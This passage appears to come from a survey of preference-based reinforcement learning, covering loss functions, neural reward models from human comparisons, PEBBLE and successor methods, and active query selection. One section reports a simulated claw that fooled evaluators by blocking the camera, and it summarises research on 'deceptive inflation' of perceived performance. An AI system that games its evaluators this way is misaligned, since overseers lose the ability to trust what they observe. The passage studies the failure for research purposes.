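| Varying threshold, $M = 10$ | minus the log of the probability above | 1.4 | infinite | 4.4 | 0.5 |

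The hinge loss, which the ranking machine uses, fits the same utility gap whether the expert's answers about a pair nearly all agree or are almost evenly split. In effect, it takes a majority vote on the pair. With the logistic loss of the Bradley-Terry model, the gap narrows as disagreement grows.

The *normal cumulative* loss does the same but is much more sensitive to gross errors. If the expert clicks the wrong button when one run is better by 10, that answer adds as much loss as 14 wrong answers where the difference is 2, compared with about 5 for the logistic loss. When an answer contradicts the fit, the loss keeps growing with the utility difference. Wirth and colleagues say in their survey that such S-shaped functions limit the effect of large differences, but this is true only for answers that agree with the fit.

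The *piecewise linear* loss counts a contradiction twice as heavily as an agreement. It fits no gap unless more than two thirds of the answers agree, and above that it widens the gap until the weights reach a fixed limit. The varying-threshold loss penalizes moderate contradictions the least. But it rules out any utility function that scores the preferred run lower by $M$ or more, so $M$ has to be larger than the worst mistake the expert might make.

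### How many comparisons the experiments took

| Method | Task | Needed | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akrour and colleagues (2011) | Robot reaching the end of a maze | 39 ranked runs | 140 without a utility function |
| Akrour and colleagues (2012) | Cancer treatment | 15 comparisons | 2 rounds when learning from a demonstration |
| Akrour and colleagues (2012) | Driving a car out of a valley | 15 comparisons | 7 rounds when learning from a demonstration |
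| Akrour and colleagues (2014) | Grid world with 25 cells | 30 comparisons | – |
| Akrour and colleagues (2014) | Balancing a pole | 2 comparisons | about 15 for Wilson and colleagues |
| Akrour and colleagues (2014) | Riding a bicycle | 15 comparisons | about 20 for Wilson and colleagues |
| Akrour and colleagues (2014) | Nao humanoid robot reaching a posture | 10 (13 states) or 24 (20 states) | – |

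The maze result is good evidence that the utility function saves the expert's time. Both versions used the same kind of evolutionary search, but in one the expert judged every candidate policy, while in the other the learned utility filtered out unpromising ones. On a second task, in which two robots had to explore an arena together, the saving was about tenfold. Fitting the utility to the policy's parameters instead of its behaviour eliminated the saving in the maze.

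The comparison counts need careful reading because the methods query the expert differently. In the 2011 method, the expert ranked each new run against all the earlier ones. Building a ranked list of 39 runs this way can take up to 171 pairwise comparisons, even if the expert places each run by binary search. In the later methods, the expert compares each new run only with the best so far.

Viewing time also differs. Wilson and colleagues' bicycle clips lasted 300 steps, while a successful run in the 2014 experiment lasted 30,000. An expert who had to watch a few successful runs to the end would spend much longer on 15 comparisons than on 20 comparisons of the short clips.

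The simulated experts were also simple. In the 2012 cancer experiment, the simulated expert preferred whichever treatment ended with the lowest sum of tumour size and toxicity. That sum is an ordinary numerical score, so the experiment doesn't test whether comparisons help with outcomes that are hard to put a number on, such as death.

### Learning without a model of the dynamics

The 2014 method still required a model of how actions change the state. Akrour and colleagues estimated this model from 1,000 random steps for the grid world and the Nao robot and from 33,000 for the pole, and they used a simulator for the bicycle. *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann, 2016) removed this requirement. Its method stores every step the agent takes while practising. Each time the utility function changes, the method rescores all the stored steps and uses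 them to estimate the long-run value of each action.

This requires a utility for single steps. They gave each state a utility $w^\top \phi(s)$ and added these up along the run. To allow for non-linear preferences, they used features of the form

$$\phi_j(s) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert s - c_j \rVert^2}{2h^2}\right),$$

where each centre $c_j$ comes from an experience the agent has already had and $h$ sets how far its influence reaches. Each feature is a smooth bump around its centre. A weighted sum of bumps can rank a moderate speed above both a slow and a fast one, which a single weight on speed can't do. This is an example of a kernel method.

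In each round, the agent made ten runs. The expert compared the run with the highest estimated utility to the best run so far, and the agent then updated its policy. Asking one question per round seems a good choice. Wirth (2017), in *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, found with an earlier algorithm that asking for a comparison, improving the policy and asking again usually worked better than collecting many comparisons at once.

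Each update limited how far the new policy could move from the old one, so the policy stayed random enough to produce varied behaviour. The method had no special rule for producing informative runs, but it still did better than *Programming by Feedback* on the grid world. On the two-link robot, 15 rounds gave a median return of −211, compared with −385 for an earlier method by two of the same researchers. Training lasted 25 rounds for the bicycle and 40 for swinging up a pendulum.

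Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann concluded that complex rules for directing exploration might be unnecessary. That is plausible for these tasks, but the tasks are small and the simulated expert made no mistakes. Random policies rarely finished the two-link task, so the researchers made sure that every run produced a usable comparison within the first three rounds. They also tuned several settings by hand on the same tasks. With a real expert, testing each setting would have required more comparisons, which the counts don't include.

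Fitting the weights with the piecewise linear loss took less than 0.1 seconds. A Bayesian version, which prioritized satisfying more answers over widening the gaps, took 80 to 150 seconds and was not consistently better.

### What the features contribute

Two comparisons were enough to learn to balance a pole, but they have only four possible combinations of answers, so most of the information must have come from somewhere else. Much of it came from the features. Akrour and colleagues described a run by how much time it spent near each of nine combinations of angle and angular speed, one of which was close to upright and still. The algorithm only had to learn that this feature deserved the highest weight. The grid world took 30 comparisons, which they blame on poor features, because each cell was a separate feature and nothing indicated which cells were next to each other.

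Someone therefore has to choose features that suit the task, and Wirth and colleagues note in their survey that this takes expert knowledge, if it is possible at all. The 2011 clusters avoid most of that work, but their number can grow exponentially as they become finer, and they can't represent anything the sensors miss. They also ignore order, so a run in which the arm tilts the glass before filling it has the same features as one in which it fills the glass first, if both runs spend the same share of time in each cluster.

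The kernel method has hundreds of weights (400 centres for the bicycle), many more than it has comparisons to learn from. It can still learn because each state consists of only a few variables and neighbouring states get similar utilities. It would fail on camera images, since two images of nearly the same scene can differ in thousands of pixels. Neural reward models, covered in the next section, learn their own features but need more comparisons.

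Good features and a small number of weights don't guarantee that a few comparisons will be enough. Wirth and Fürnkranz (2015), in *On Learning From Game Annotations*, learned to evaluate chess positions from annotated games. They turned the annotators' symbols into comparisons and fitted a ranking machine to features from an existing chess program. They put the learned evaluation back into the program and ran tournaments between different versions. The best results came close to a very strong hand-written evaluation, but they took the 2.12 million comparisons mentioned earlier, even with only 15 features.

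This number is not a minimum, and it probably overstates the human effort, because an annotator who grades 20 positions can produce up to 190 pairs. Still, the number is about 50,000 times the upper end of the survey's range for small problems.

One reason is that no algorithm chose the questions, so many of the comparisons may have added little. Another is that the 15 features can't represent everything an annotator sees. A player may judge a position by a specific sequence of moves that none of the features captures, and that judgment is then effectively noise in the training data. In the pole experiment, by contrast, the simulated expert preferred the run that stayed up longest, a preference the features could express well.

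The annotators also had different playing styles and sometimes contradicted each other. In his dissertation, Wirth measured how often their comparisons agreed with the hand-written evaluation and tried an S-shaped loss instead of the hinge loss. He concluded that noise is the most serious problem in learning from human preferences.

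## Training a neural reward model from human comparisons

The methods in the last section worked well only when someone had chosen good features. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had a neural network learn the features from joint readings for simulated robots and screen images for video games. They wanted to handle tasks where people can recognise the desired behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it, and to let non-experts do the teaching.

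### Short clips and a score for every step

Three processes run at once. The policy trains on the scores a reward model gives each of its steps. A person compares pairs of short clips from the policy's runs. The reward model retrains as these comparisons arrive, and the policy continues training on the new scores.

Akrour and colleagues had asked people to compare whole runs. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds, which usually began in different states. The person could choose the left clip, the right clip, a tie or "can't tell", and the program discarded the "can't tell" pairs. People took three to five seconds on average to answer. The experiments used about a hundred times as many comparisons as those of Akrour and colleagues, but less than ten times as much human time. Christiano and colleagues tried to use the shortest clips for which answer time was still roughly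 proportional to clip length. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on.

The Bradley-Terry model uses the sum of a clip's step scores as the clip's utility. Suppose one clip of the arm shows a smooth carry, with step scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and another ends in a spill, with scores of 0.6, 0.5 and −0.9. The totals are 1.2 and 0.2, so the model predicts a 73% probability that the person will prefer the first clip. If the person does prefer it, training raises all three scores in the first clip and lowers all three in the second, including those of the two harmless steps before the spill.

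The Bradley-Terry model implies that people almost never get an obvious comparison wrong, but in practice anyone can press the wrong key. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random, which changes the predicted probability from $P$ to

$$P' = 0.9\,P + 0.05.$$

No single answer can then add more than $-\log 0.05 \approx 3$ to the loss. With the plain logistic loss, a wrong click on a pair whose utilities differ by 10 would add 10.

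They trained three reward networks, each on its own random resample of the answers, and used the average of their normalised scores as the reward. To choose queries, the program drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and showed those on which the networks' predictions varied most. It would likely select a pair if the networks put the first clip's chance of winning at 90%, 50% and 10%, but would pass it over if all three put it at 50%.

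Because the reward kept changing, the researchers trained the policy with on-policy algorithms, which learn only from fresh experience. In the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons showed behavior from the untrained policy. The rate of new comparisons then fell gradually, reaching half its initial value after two million steps.

Christiano and colleagues removed other clues about the task. In the standard versions of several robot tasks, a run ends when the robot falls over, so the agent could infer that falling is bad. They replaced such endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn about. In the games, they blacked out the score.

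### Results with human and synthetic labels

They tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. For comparison, a simulated teacher gave synthetic labels based on the true reward.

On the robot tasks, training with 700 synthetic labels worked nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward, and training with 1,400 worked slightly better. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was better shaped, because it gave positive scores to behaviour that usually leads to high rewards later. They also collected 700 human labels per task. These ranged from half as useful as synthetic labels to equally useful, except on Ant, a four-legged robot, where the human labels did much better. The instructions had told people to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright, which turned out to be a helpful hint.

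The games were harder and took 5,500 human labels each. Human labels worked about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often gave results similar to those from 40% fewer synthetic labels.

| Game | With synthetic labels | With human labels |
|---|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | Matched or nearly matched training on the true score, with 3,300 labels | – |
| Seaquest | Came close in the end, but learned more slowly | – |
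| Qbert | Came close in the end, but learned more slowly | Never beat the first level, possibly because short clips were confusing |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | Improved a lot but never matched it | – |
| Enduro | Hard to learn, as with the true score | Did better than the same algorithm with the true score, because people rewarded progress towards passing other cars |

Each human result comes from a single run, so small differences between the results from human and synthetic labels mean little. The labellers also followed written rules. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, they had to prefer the clip in which the robot moved further to the right and use its height only to break ties. The experiment therefore shows that people can apply a rule to short clips quickly and fairly reliably, but it is weaker evidence that the method can learn a goal that people have in mind but haven't written down.

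In the best-known result, Christiano and colleagues taught Hopper to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience during training. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward by hand, which produced a much less elegant backflip. With 800 comparisons they taught a two-legged robot, Half-Cheetah, to run on one leg, and with about 1,300 they taught a car in Enduro to keep level with the traffic. The researchers made all these comparisons themselves.

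"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" estimates that 5,000 labels would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for one Atari run cost about $25. It argues that, at those prices, reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns. Later researchers still tried to reduce it, because a robot's owner is unlikely to answer 5,000 questions.

### Which parts of the method mattered

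In experiments with synthetic labels, Christiano and colleagues removed or changed one component of their method at a time. The method performed badly when they requested all the comparisons at the start of training. On Pong, this sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but did not score, so the same volley went on indefinitely. Clips from an untrained policy contain few examples of good play, so the reward model cannot learn from them which later behavior to reward.

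The method for choosing queries mattered much less. Random queries did as well as queries chosen by disagreement on some tasks, and better on a few. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, later found a similar pattern. Choosing uncertain pairs helped on a four-legged walking task and on the harder robot-arm tasks, but made little difference for two-legged walking, running, closing a drawer or opening a window. (The next section covers how to choose queries.)

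Replacing clips with single frames made each comparison much less useful. Longer clips gave more information per answer but less per frame.

One test replaced the comparisons with the true total reward of each clip. Although the totals contain strictly more information, the reward model learned much better from comparisons on the robot tasks. This is probably because rewards varied widely in size, which made them hard for a network to predict, whereas learning from comparisons only requires ranking the clips correctly. On the games, where rewards had been reduced to little more than their sign, neither approach was consistently better.

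### When the camera hides the failure

OpenAI reported one failure alongside the backflip, in which the simulated claw from the first section blocked the camera's view of an object instead of grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

More labels from the same camera view would not have fixed the problem. Suppose the expert values a real grasp at 10 and a miss at 0, and believes that 60% of claws in that position are holding the object. If a real grasp and a fake one look the same on camera, the expert values both at 6. The reward model then learns to give both the same score, even if it has access to joint positions that could tell them apart, and more labels would only make it more certain of that wrong score. The policy learns whichever of the two is easier.

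*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) describes two ways training can go wrong when evaluators see only part of what happens. In *deceptive inflation*, the policy behaves so that evaluators systematically overestimate its return, as with the claw. In *overjustification*, the policy does worse at the task so that evaluators don't underestimate it. For example, the arm might stop halfway to the table and turn the glass towards the camera to show the expert that it is still full. The paper proposes modelling what evaluators believe when they see a clip and accounting for those beliefs when learning from their answers. This requires knowing how the beliefs go wrong, and in the claw's case a second camera would be simpler.

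Christiano and colleagues had run into the same limit in their robot tasks. The standard rewards penalise large motor forces, but people can't see forces in a video, so the researchers dropped the penalty. A robot trained this way might wear out its motors without any labeller noticing.

Simulated teachers don't have this problem because they answer from the true reward, which can depend on anything in the state. Most results in the rest of this section come from simulated teachers, so they can't show how often a policy would learn to fool a person.

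### PEBBLE

PEBBLE, by Lee and colleagues, keeps the reward model but changes how the policy explores and learns. It reduces the number of human labels needed, and several later methods build on it.

The first change concerns the start of training. An untrained policy mostly twitches, so a comparison of two of its clips tells the reward model little. PEBBLE therefore spends its first 10,000 steps exploring without asking anything. During this phase, the reward for visiting a state $s$ is

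$$r^{\text{int}}(s) = \log \lVert s - s^{(k)} \rVert,$$

where $s^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest state among those already visited. A state at a distance of 0.1 from this neighbour earns −2.3, while one at a distance of 1 earns 0, so the policy spreads out. The expert's first questions then show behaviour that differs in visible ways.

The second change is off-policy learning. Christiano and colleagues' on-policy algorithms discard experience after using it, so the policy needs a lot of new experience to adapt to each change in the reward. PEBBLE stores every step and reuses it. The policy therefore adapts to the expert's answers sooner, and the next questions can be about better behaviour.

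PEBBLE's third change is to rescore all stored steps whenever the reward model is updated, much as Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann had done with their kernel method in 2016. Each new answer can then correct what the policy learned from old experience. Suppose an early reward model scores a fast swing over the laptop at 0.8, and later answers lower the score to −0.6. Without rescoring, the old swings in storage would keep the 0.8, and the policy would still learn from them that swinging fast is good.

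Lee and colleagues compared PEBBLE with a version of Christiano and colleagues' method that used a newer on-policy algorithm, PPO. On three simulated bodies (Walker, Cheetah and Quadruped), PEBBLE with 1,400 synthetic labels matched its own learning algorithm trained on the true reward. The older method did worse than PPO trained on the true reward, even with 2,100 labels. On Quadruped, rescoring improved the results greatly, and exploring first improved them further. Exploring first also helped the older method on two of the three bodies, so the benefit doesn't depend on off-policy learning.

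PEBBLE also matched training on the true reward on six robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, a widely used collection of simulated manipulation tasks. But some of these tasks took tens of thousands of labels, with budgets of up to 50,000. At four seconds per label, a person would need about 55 hours to provide 50,000.

The researchers also taught some behaviours themselves, using one-second clips and at most an hour of human time. Hopper learned a backflip from 50 answers, compared with 900 in 2017. Different people gave the answers and decided what counted as a good backflip, so the comparison is not controlled. In another test, Walker had earned the maximum score on a hand-written reward by walking on one leg, and it learned to walk on both after 200 human answers.

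### Getting more out of each label

*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) added two techniques to PEBBLE. The first uses the reward model to label pairs that nobody has judged. If the model predicts a winner with more than 99% confidence (99.9% on some tasks), the algorithm treats the prediction as an answer, called a *pseudo-label*, and trains the model on it. The high threshold excludes most wrong predictions, and performance dropped when the researchers lowered it to 95%.

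The second technique cuts a shorter piece from each clip and assumes that the expert's preference stays the same. Cropping also makes the pseudo-labels more useful. If two full clips differ by 5 in total score, the model already assigns a 99.3% probability to the higher-scoring clip being preferred, and training on that prediction changes almost nothing. If shorter pieces of the same clips differ by only 1, the probability is 73%, so the pseudo-label has a much stronger effect. But if the expert rejected a clip because of a spill at the end, a piece that leaves out the spill will carry the wrong label.

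On a Walker task with 100 labels, each technique helped on its own, and the combination worked best. With 400 labels, SURF matched training on the true reward on Window Open, a Meta-World task. Park and colleagues compare this with 2,500 labels for PEBBLE, about six times as many. But Lee and colleagues chose 2,500 as a budget to test PEBBLE with, not as the minimum it needed, so the real saving may be smaller. PEBBLE did fall far behind with 400 labels.

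Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, changed how the policy explores after the questions begin. Their method, RUNE, adds a bonus for steps on which the reward networks disagree:

$$r^{\text{total}} = \text{mean of the scores} + \beta_t \times \text{standard deviation of the scores}.$$

Suppose the three networks score a new way of gripping the glass at 0.8, 0.2 and −0.4, and all score the usual grip at 0.3. The new grip has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of about 0.49. With $\beta_t = 0.5$, its total is about 0.44, so the policy tries it, and the expert may then see it in a query. The weight $\beta_t$ shrinks during training, and once it falls below about 0.2, the usual grip has the higher total unless new answers have changed the scores.

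With 2,500 labels on a door-unlocking task, RUNE raised the final success rate from 64% to 80%. With 10,000 labels on Sweep Into, in which the arm sweeps an object into a hole, it raised the rate from 80% to 100%. But each method had only five runs, and the spread in the 80% baseline on Sweep Into matches four complete successes and one failure, so one bad run could explain the whole difference on that task.

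*Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald, 2022) addresses a weakness of the reward network, which scores each step separately and has no information about what an action leads to. Two sets of motor commands may both tip the glass, but a label about one need not affect the score of the other. The paper's method, REED, trains part of the network to predict a compressed description of the next state. This training needs no labels, so it can use every step the policy has taken. The reward is then a weighted sum of the learned features. Commands with the same outcome get similar features, so a label about one can affect the scores of both.

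*Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the work, compares all these methods and Meta-Reward-Net (MRN) on the same tasks. MRN adjusts the reward model according to how well the policy's value estimates perform. The figures below are average returns over the course of training, where 1 equals the result of training on the true reward. A simulated teacher that made no mistakes gave the labels.

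| Method | Walker, 50 labels | Walker, 500 | Cheetah, 50 | Cheetah, 500 | Sweep Into, 2,500 | Sweep Into, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| SURF | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| RUNE | 0.23 | 0.76 | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| MRN | 0.38 | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| REED (contrastive) | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.21 | 0.47 |

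REED helps most when labels are scarce. Metcalf and colleagues say that with 50 labels it performs as well as existing methods do with 500, which slightly overstates its results on the two bodies shown here. RUNE does about as well as PEBBLE on most of these tasks, including Sweep Into, so its exploration bonus looks less valuable here than in Liang and colleagues' own tests. Those tests measured final success rather than average return, which may explain part of the difference. SURF and REED both use unlabelled experience to train the reward model, and they clearly outperform the others on Walker and Cheetah with 50 labels.

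REED's performance also depends on how the prediction task is set up. In the contrastive version, the network must pick the true next state from a set of candidates. A version without the other candidates did well on the simulated bodies but very poorly on Sweep Into and a button-pressing task.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Some recent work replaces human labels with cheaper ones from a vision-language model, which can process both images and text. In *Preference VLM* (2025), the model answers most of the comparisons and a person answers selected ones. On robot-arm tasks, this matched or beat existing methods with half as much human labelling. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) includes two methods that use no human labels and have the model compare single images. A single image doesn't show speed and often doesn't show depth, so the model's answers seem at least as vulnerable to the camera-angle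 problem as a person's.

*Residual Reward Models* (2025) combines a PEBBLE-style reward model with prior knowledge, such as a reward inferred from 50 demonstrations, so the model doesn't have to learn the whole task from comparisons. *SENIOR* improves on RUNE's exploration method by encouraging the policy to visit states with a high predicted preference and few previous visits. Together with a new way of choosing queries, this beat five other methods on six simulated and four real-world manipulation tasks.

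The strongest recent results on a broad set of Meta-World tasks come from a method that plans ahead. Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023) had shown in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* that learning a model of the dynamics greatly reduces the practice needed. The model can also generate imagined clips for the expert to compare, so the robot can learn that the expert dislikes a dangerous movement without performing it.

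Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, add optimism about whatever the agent is unsure of. At each step, the agent imagines many sequences of $H$ actions and looks for the one with the highest value of

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t \big(\hat r_t + \lambda_r \sigma^r_t + \lambda_d \sigma^d_t\big) + \gamma^H \big(\hat q_H + \lambda_q \sigma^q_H\big).$$

Here $\hat r_t$ is the predicted reward and $\hat q_H$ the predicted return after the last imagined step. The $\sigma$ terms measure uncertainty about the reward, the dynamics and that later return, and the $\lambda$ weights adjust automatically. The agent carries out only the first action, then replans. Once it has used up its queries, it switches to an ordinary learned policy.

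Nabail and colleagues tested UBP2 on ten tasks with simulated labels, using label budgets common in earlier work. Its success rate, averaged over a million training steps, was 76.1%, compared with 61.6% for MRN and 60.8% for RUNE. The lead was largest on difficult tasks such as opening a drawer (78% against 38% and 36%) and hammering (30% against 8% and 5%). UBP2 did about as well as RUNE on Sweep Into and slightly worse on pressing a coffee machine's button.

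Their ablations help to explain the improvement:

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Full UBP2 | 76.1% |
| Without reward uncertainty | 75.5% |
| Without uncertainty about later return | 74.3% |
| Without uncertainty about the dynamics | 69.8% |
| Without optimistic choice of queries | 69.3% |
| Without any of these | 62.6% |

On its own, planning with a learned model barely beats RUNE, so most of the gain comes from directing the exploration and the queries. Uncertainty about the reward, which RUNE's bonus is based on, contributes the least. This may be partly because the terms overlap, since an agent that is unsure of the reward will also be unsure of the later return.

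These averages depend on how quickly a method learns as well as on its final success rate. They show that UBP2 needs less practice with the usual number of labels, but not that it needs fewer labels. Nabail and colleagues tested smaller label budgets on only two tasks, and UBP2 remained effective on both.

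## Choosing which comparison to ask for next

A choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information. Many choices carry much less, and a choice between nearly identical clips carries almost none. Several methods therefore estimate how useful each possible pair would be and show the expert the pair with the highest estimate. Researchers call this *active learning* and the rule that scores the pairs an *acquisition function*.

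### Cutting away possible preferences

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, taught driving preferences to a simulated car that shares the road with other vehicles. The utility of a drive is a weighted sum of features, $U(\tau) = w^\top \psi(\tau)$, and the learner has to find the weights $w$. The features might include the car's speed, its distance from other cars and how well it keeps to its lane. Multiplying $w$ by a positive number leaves the ranking of drives unchanged, so the learner only considers weight vectors of length 1 or less. These vectors fill a ball, and each answer cuts part of it away.

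Suppose the learner has 1,000 candidate weight vectors, and 700 of them favour the first of two clips. The learner discards 300 candidates if the expert picks the first clip and 700 if the expert picks the second, so the comparison is sure to remove at least 300. A pair that splits the candidates evenly removes 500 whichever clip the expert picks, and ten such splits in a row would leave about one candidate.

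Real experts make mistakes, so the learner lowers the probability of the candidates that disagree with an answer instead of deleting them. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, write the resulting rule, called *volume removal*, as

$$\max_{\tau_1, \tau_2} \; \min\Big\{ \mathbb{E}_w\big[1 - P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2 \mid w)\big], \;\; \mathbb{E}_w\big[1 - P(\tau_2 \succ \tau_1 \mid w)\big] \Big\}.$$

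Each term is the volume that one of the two possible answers would remove. The rule picks the pair that makes the smaller volume as large as possible.

Sadigh and colleagues' method builds each pair instead of choosing it from existing recordings. An optimiser adjusts the starting state, the other vehicles' movements and two sequences of driving commands until the score stops rising. In simulation, the method found the right weights faster than methods that did not choose their questions or could not build them.

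The rule optimizes only the next question because finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable. With $\ln(1/\epsilon)$ times as many questions as the best possible strategy, the rule removes at least a share $1 - \epsilon$ of the volume that strategy would remove. Three times as many questions are therefore enough to remove 95% of that volume.

### The trouble with identical clips

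Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, found that this rule is seriously flawed because it gives two identical clips the highest possible score. Under every weight vector, each answer has a probability of 50%, so either answer halves the probability of every candidate vector. The formula counts this as removing half the volume, the most any question can guarantee. But the probabilities must sum to one, so the learner rescales them, which returns each to its original value.

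Bıyık and colleagues argue that volume removal worked anyway because the optimiser usually fails to find the true maximum. The score has many local peaks, and the search tends to stop at a lower one that happens to correspond to a useful question.

Clips that are merely similar also cause problems. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to learn how fast to move when reaching for plates. The user's ideal speed could be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second. Asking whether 4.9 or 5.1 is better splits this range in half, but hardly anyone could tell the two movements apart.

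### Information gain

Bıyık and colleagues replaced volume removal with *information gain*, the amount that an answer is expected to reveal about the weights. For a question $Q$ with answer $q$, it equals

$$I = H(q \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_w\big[H(q \mid w, Q)\big],$$

where $H$ is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about what the expert will answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the expert's weights, which is high when the expert finds the clips about equally good. A question scores well if the learner can't predict the answer but the expert can give it confidently.

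Suppose only two equally likely sets of weights remain, one describing a hurried driver and the other a cautious one. If the two clips are identical, both drivers choose at random, so both terms are 1 bit and the information gain is 0. In another pair, the car overtakes in the first clip and stays behind in the second. The hurried driver picks overtaking 90% of the time and the cautious driver 10%. Averaged over the two drivers, the answer is still 50/50, so the first term is again 1 bit. But each driver's own answer has only 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the second term is 0.47 bits and the gain is 0.53 bits.

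The table lists scores for these two questions and two others under four rules. *Entropy* uses only the first term of the formula. *Disagreement* is the variance of the predictions, a rule Christiano and colleagues used with their three reward networks.

| Chance of choosing the first clip (hurried, cautious) | Volume removal | Entropy | Disagreement | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% (identical clips) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
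| 90%, 10% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| 65%, 35% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 99%, 69% | 0.16 | 0.63 | 0.02 | 0.15 |

Volume removal gives the first three questions the same score and ranks them all above the fourth, even though one of the three compares identical clips and is useless. With two clips, its score depends only on the average predicted probability, so it ranks questions exactly as entropy does. Disagreement scores the identical clips as useless, but it gives the third and fourth questions the same score. Information gain rates the fourth about twice as high as the third, because a hurried driver would almost never choose the fourth question's second clip. If the expert does choose it, the probability that they are hurried drops from 50% to 3%.

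For the plates, if utility falls by 1 for every metre per second away from the ideal speed, the same calculation gives about 0.007 bits of information for the choice between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second. It gives about 0.74 bits for the choice between 2.5 and 7.5, but volume removal scores the two questions the same.

Information gain also provides a rule for when to stop asking. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's gain, for example for the user's time, and prove that the learner should stop once every remaining question's penalty exceeds its gain. The rule works because answers to other questions may overlap with what a question would have revealed, but they never increase its expected gain. Someone still has to decide how many bits a minute of the user's time is worth. In the experiments, Bıyık and colleagues tuned the penalty on 100 simulated users before testing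 it on 100 others.

### Easier questions and better results

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules on four simulated tasks: an abstract linear system, driving, tossing an object into a basket, and reaching past obstacles with a Fetch robot arm. For each task they drew 100 random weight vectors to act as users and let each rule choose from 500,000 random pairs. Information gain learned the weights faster on all four. The simulated users also gave fewer wrong answers with information gain than with volume removal, especially early on, and slightly fewer than with random questions.

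Adding an "about equal" option helped volume removal because identical clips no longer get the top score. That score now goes to questions whose three answers are equally likely, while a simulated user who sees no difference between the clips answers "about equal" 46% of the time and picks each clip 27% of the time. When both methods used the option, information gain still learned faster than volume removal.

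The next experiments used real people, 15 for the driving and tossing tasks and 12 for the physical Fetch robot. Each person answered 30 questions per task, 15 from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced each question.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| "It was easy to choose", on a scale of 1 to 7 | Higher for information gain on all three tasks (p < 0.005) |
| Pairs that the user could not tell apart | Several with volume removal; significantly fewer with information gain for driving and tossing |
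| Which learned behaviour fits the user's preferences better | Information gain, for driving and tossing (p < 0.05); not tested on the Fetch robot |

The last row is the study's only measure of accuracy, because nobody can count wrong answers without knowing a real person's true weights. It is a good measure because users care about the final behaviour. The study shows that information gain beats volume removal with real users, but it did not test whether information gain beats choosing questions at random. Participants had also ranked the features in plain language beforehand to keep their answers consistent, which probably made them behave more like the model than ordinary users would.

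### What else makes a question worth asking

Kaufmann and colleagues warn that the entropy rule, which remains popular, selects the questions that are hardest for the expert to answer because it selects those whose answers are hardest to predict. This problem gets worse as learning goes on. Early in training, an answer may be unpredictable because the learner knows little about the expert. Once the learner knows the weights well, the only unpredictable answers left are for pairs that the expert finds about equally good.

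Besides uncertainty and ease, they list four other considerations: relevance to the current policy, the quality of the trajectories, diversity and cost.

Relevance matters because information gain treats all knowledge about the weights as equally useful. Learning how strongly a driver dislikes reversing on a motorway might take several questions, and the answers would change nothing if no sensible policy would reverse there. The expected utility of selection, described earlier, avoids this by counting only information that could lead to a better run.

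Poor trajectories are hard to compare, even when the question is informative in theory. A car that follows arbitrary commands may swerve across the road in both clips, which gives the user little basis for expressing a preference about overtaking. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) instead draws several sets of weights from the learner's current beliefs and shows the user the best trajectory for each. Both clips then look like purposeful driving by people with different priorities. The comparison is also more relevant because the clips show behaviour that the car might actually adopt.

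A learner that prepares several questions at once has to make sure they differ. Bıyık and Sadigh prepare questions in batches so that the user doesn't have to wait while the computer optimises each new one. The ten highest-scoring questions tend to be nearly identical, so the answer to one makes the rest redundant. Their *successive elimination* method starts from the 200 best questions, finds the two most similar, drops the one with the lower score, and repeats this until ten remain. However, the learner can't use the first answer in a batch to choose the second question. In the worst case, batches of ten may need ten times as many questions for the same guarantee, because the proof counts only the best question in each batch.

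When a simulator produces the clips, the main drawback of asking for another comparison is usually the time it takes the user. When a real robot has to perform both runs, a dangerous or clumsy run is also a drawback, however informative it is.

### Learning preferences and dynamics together

The simulated car's learner had a model of how commands would move the car. If the dynamics are unknown, the learner can't build the clips that would be most useful to show the expert, and it has to explore to find out what is possible. The 2017 survey listed the need to explore both the dynamics and the expert's preferences as an open problem.

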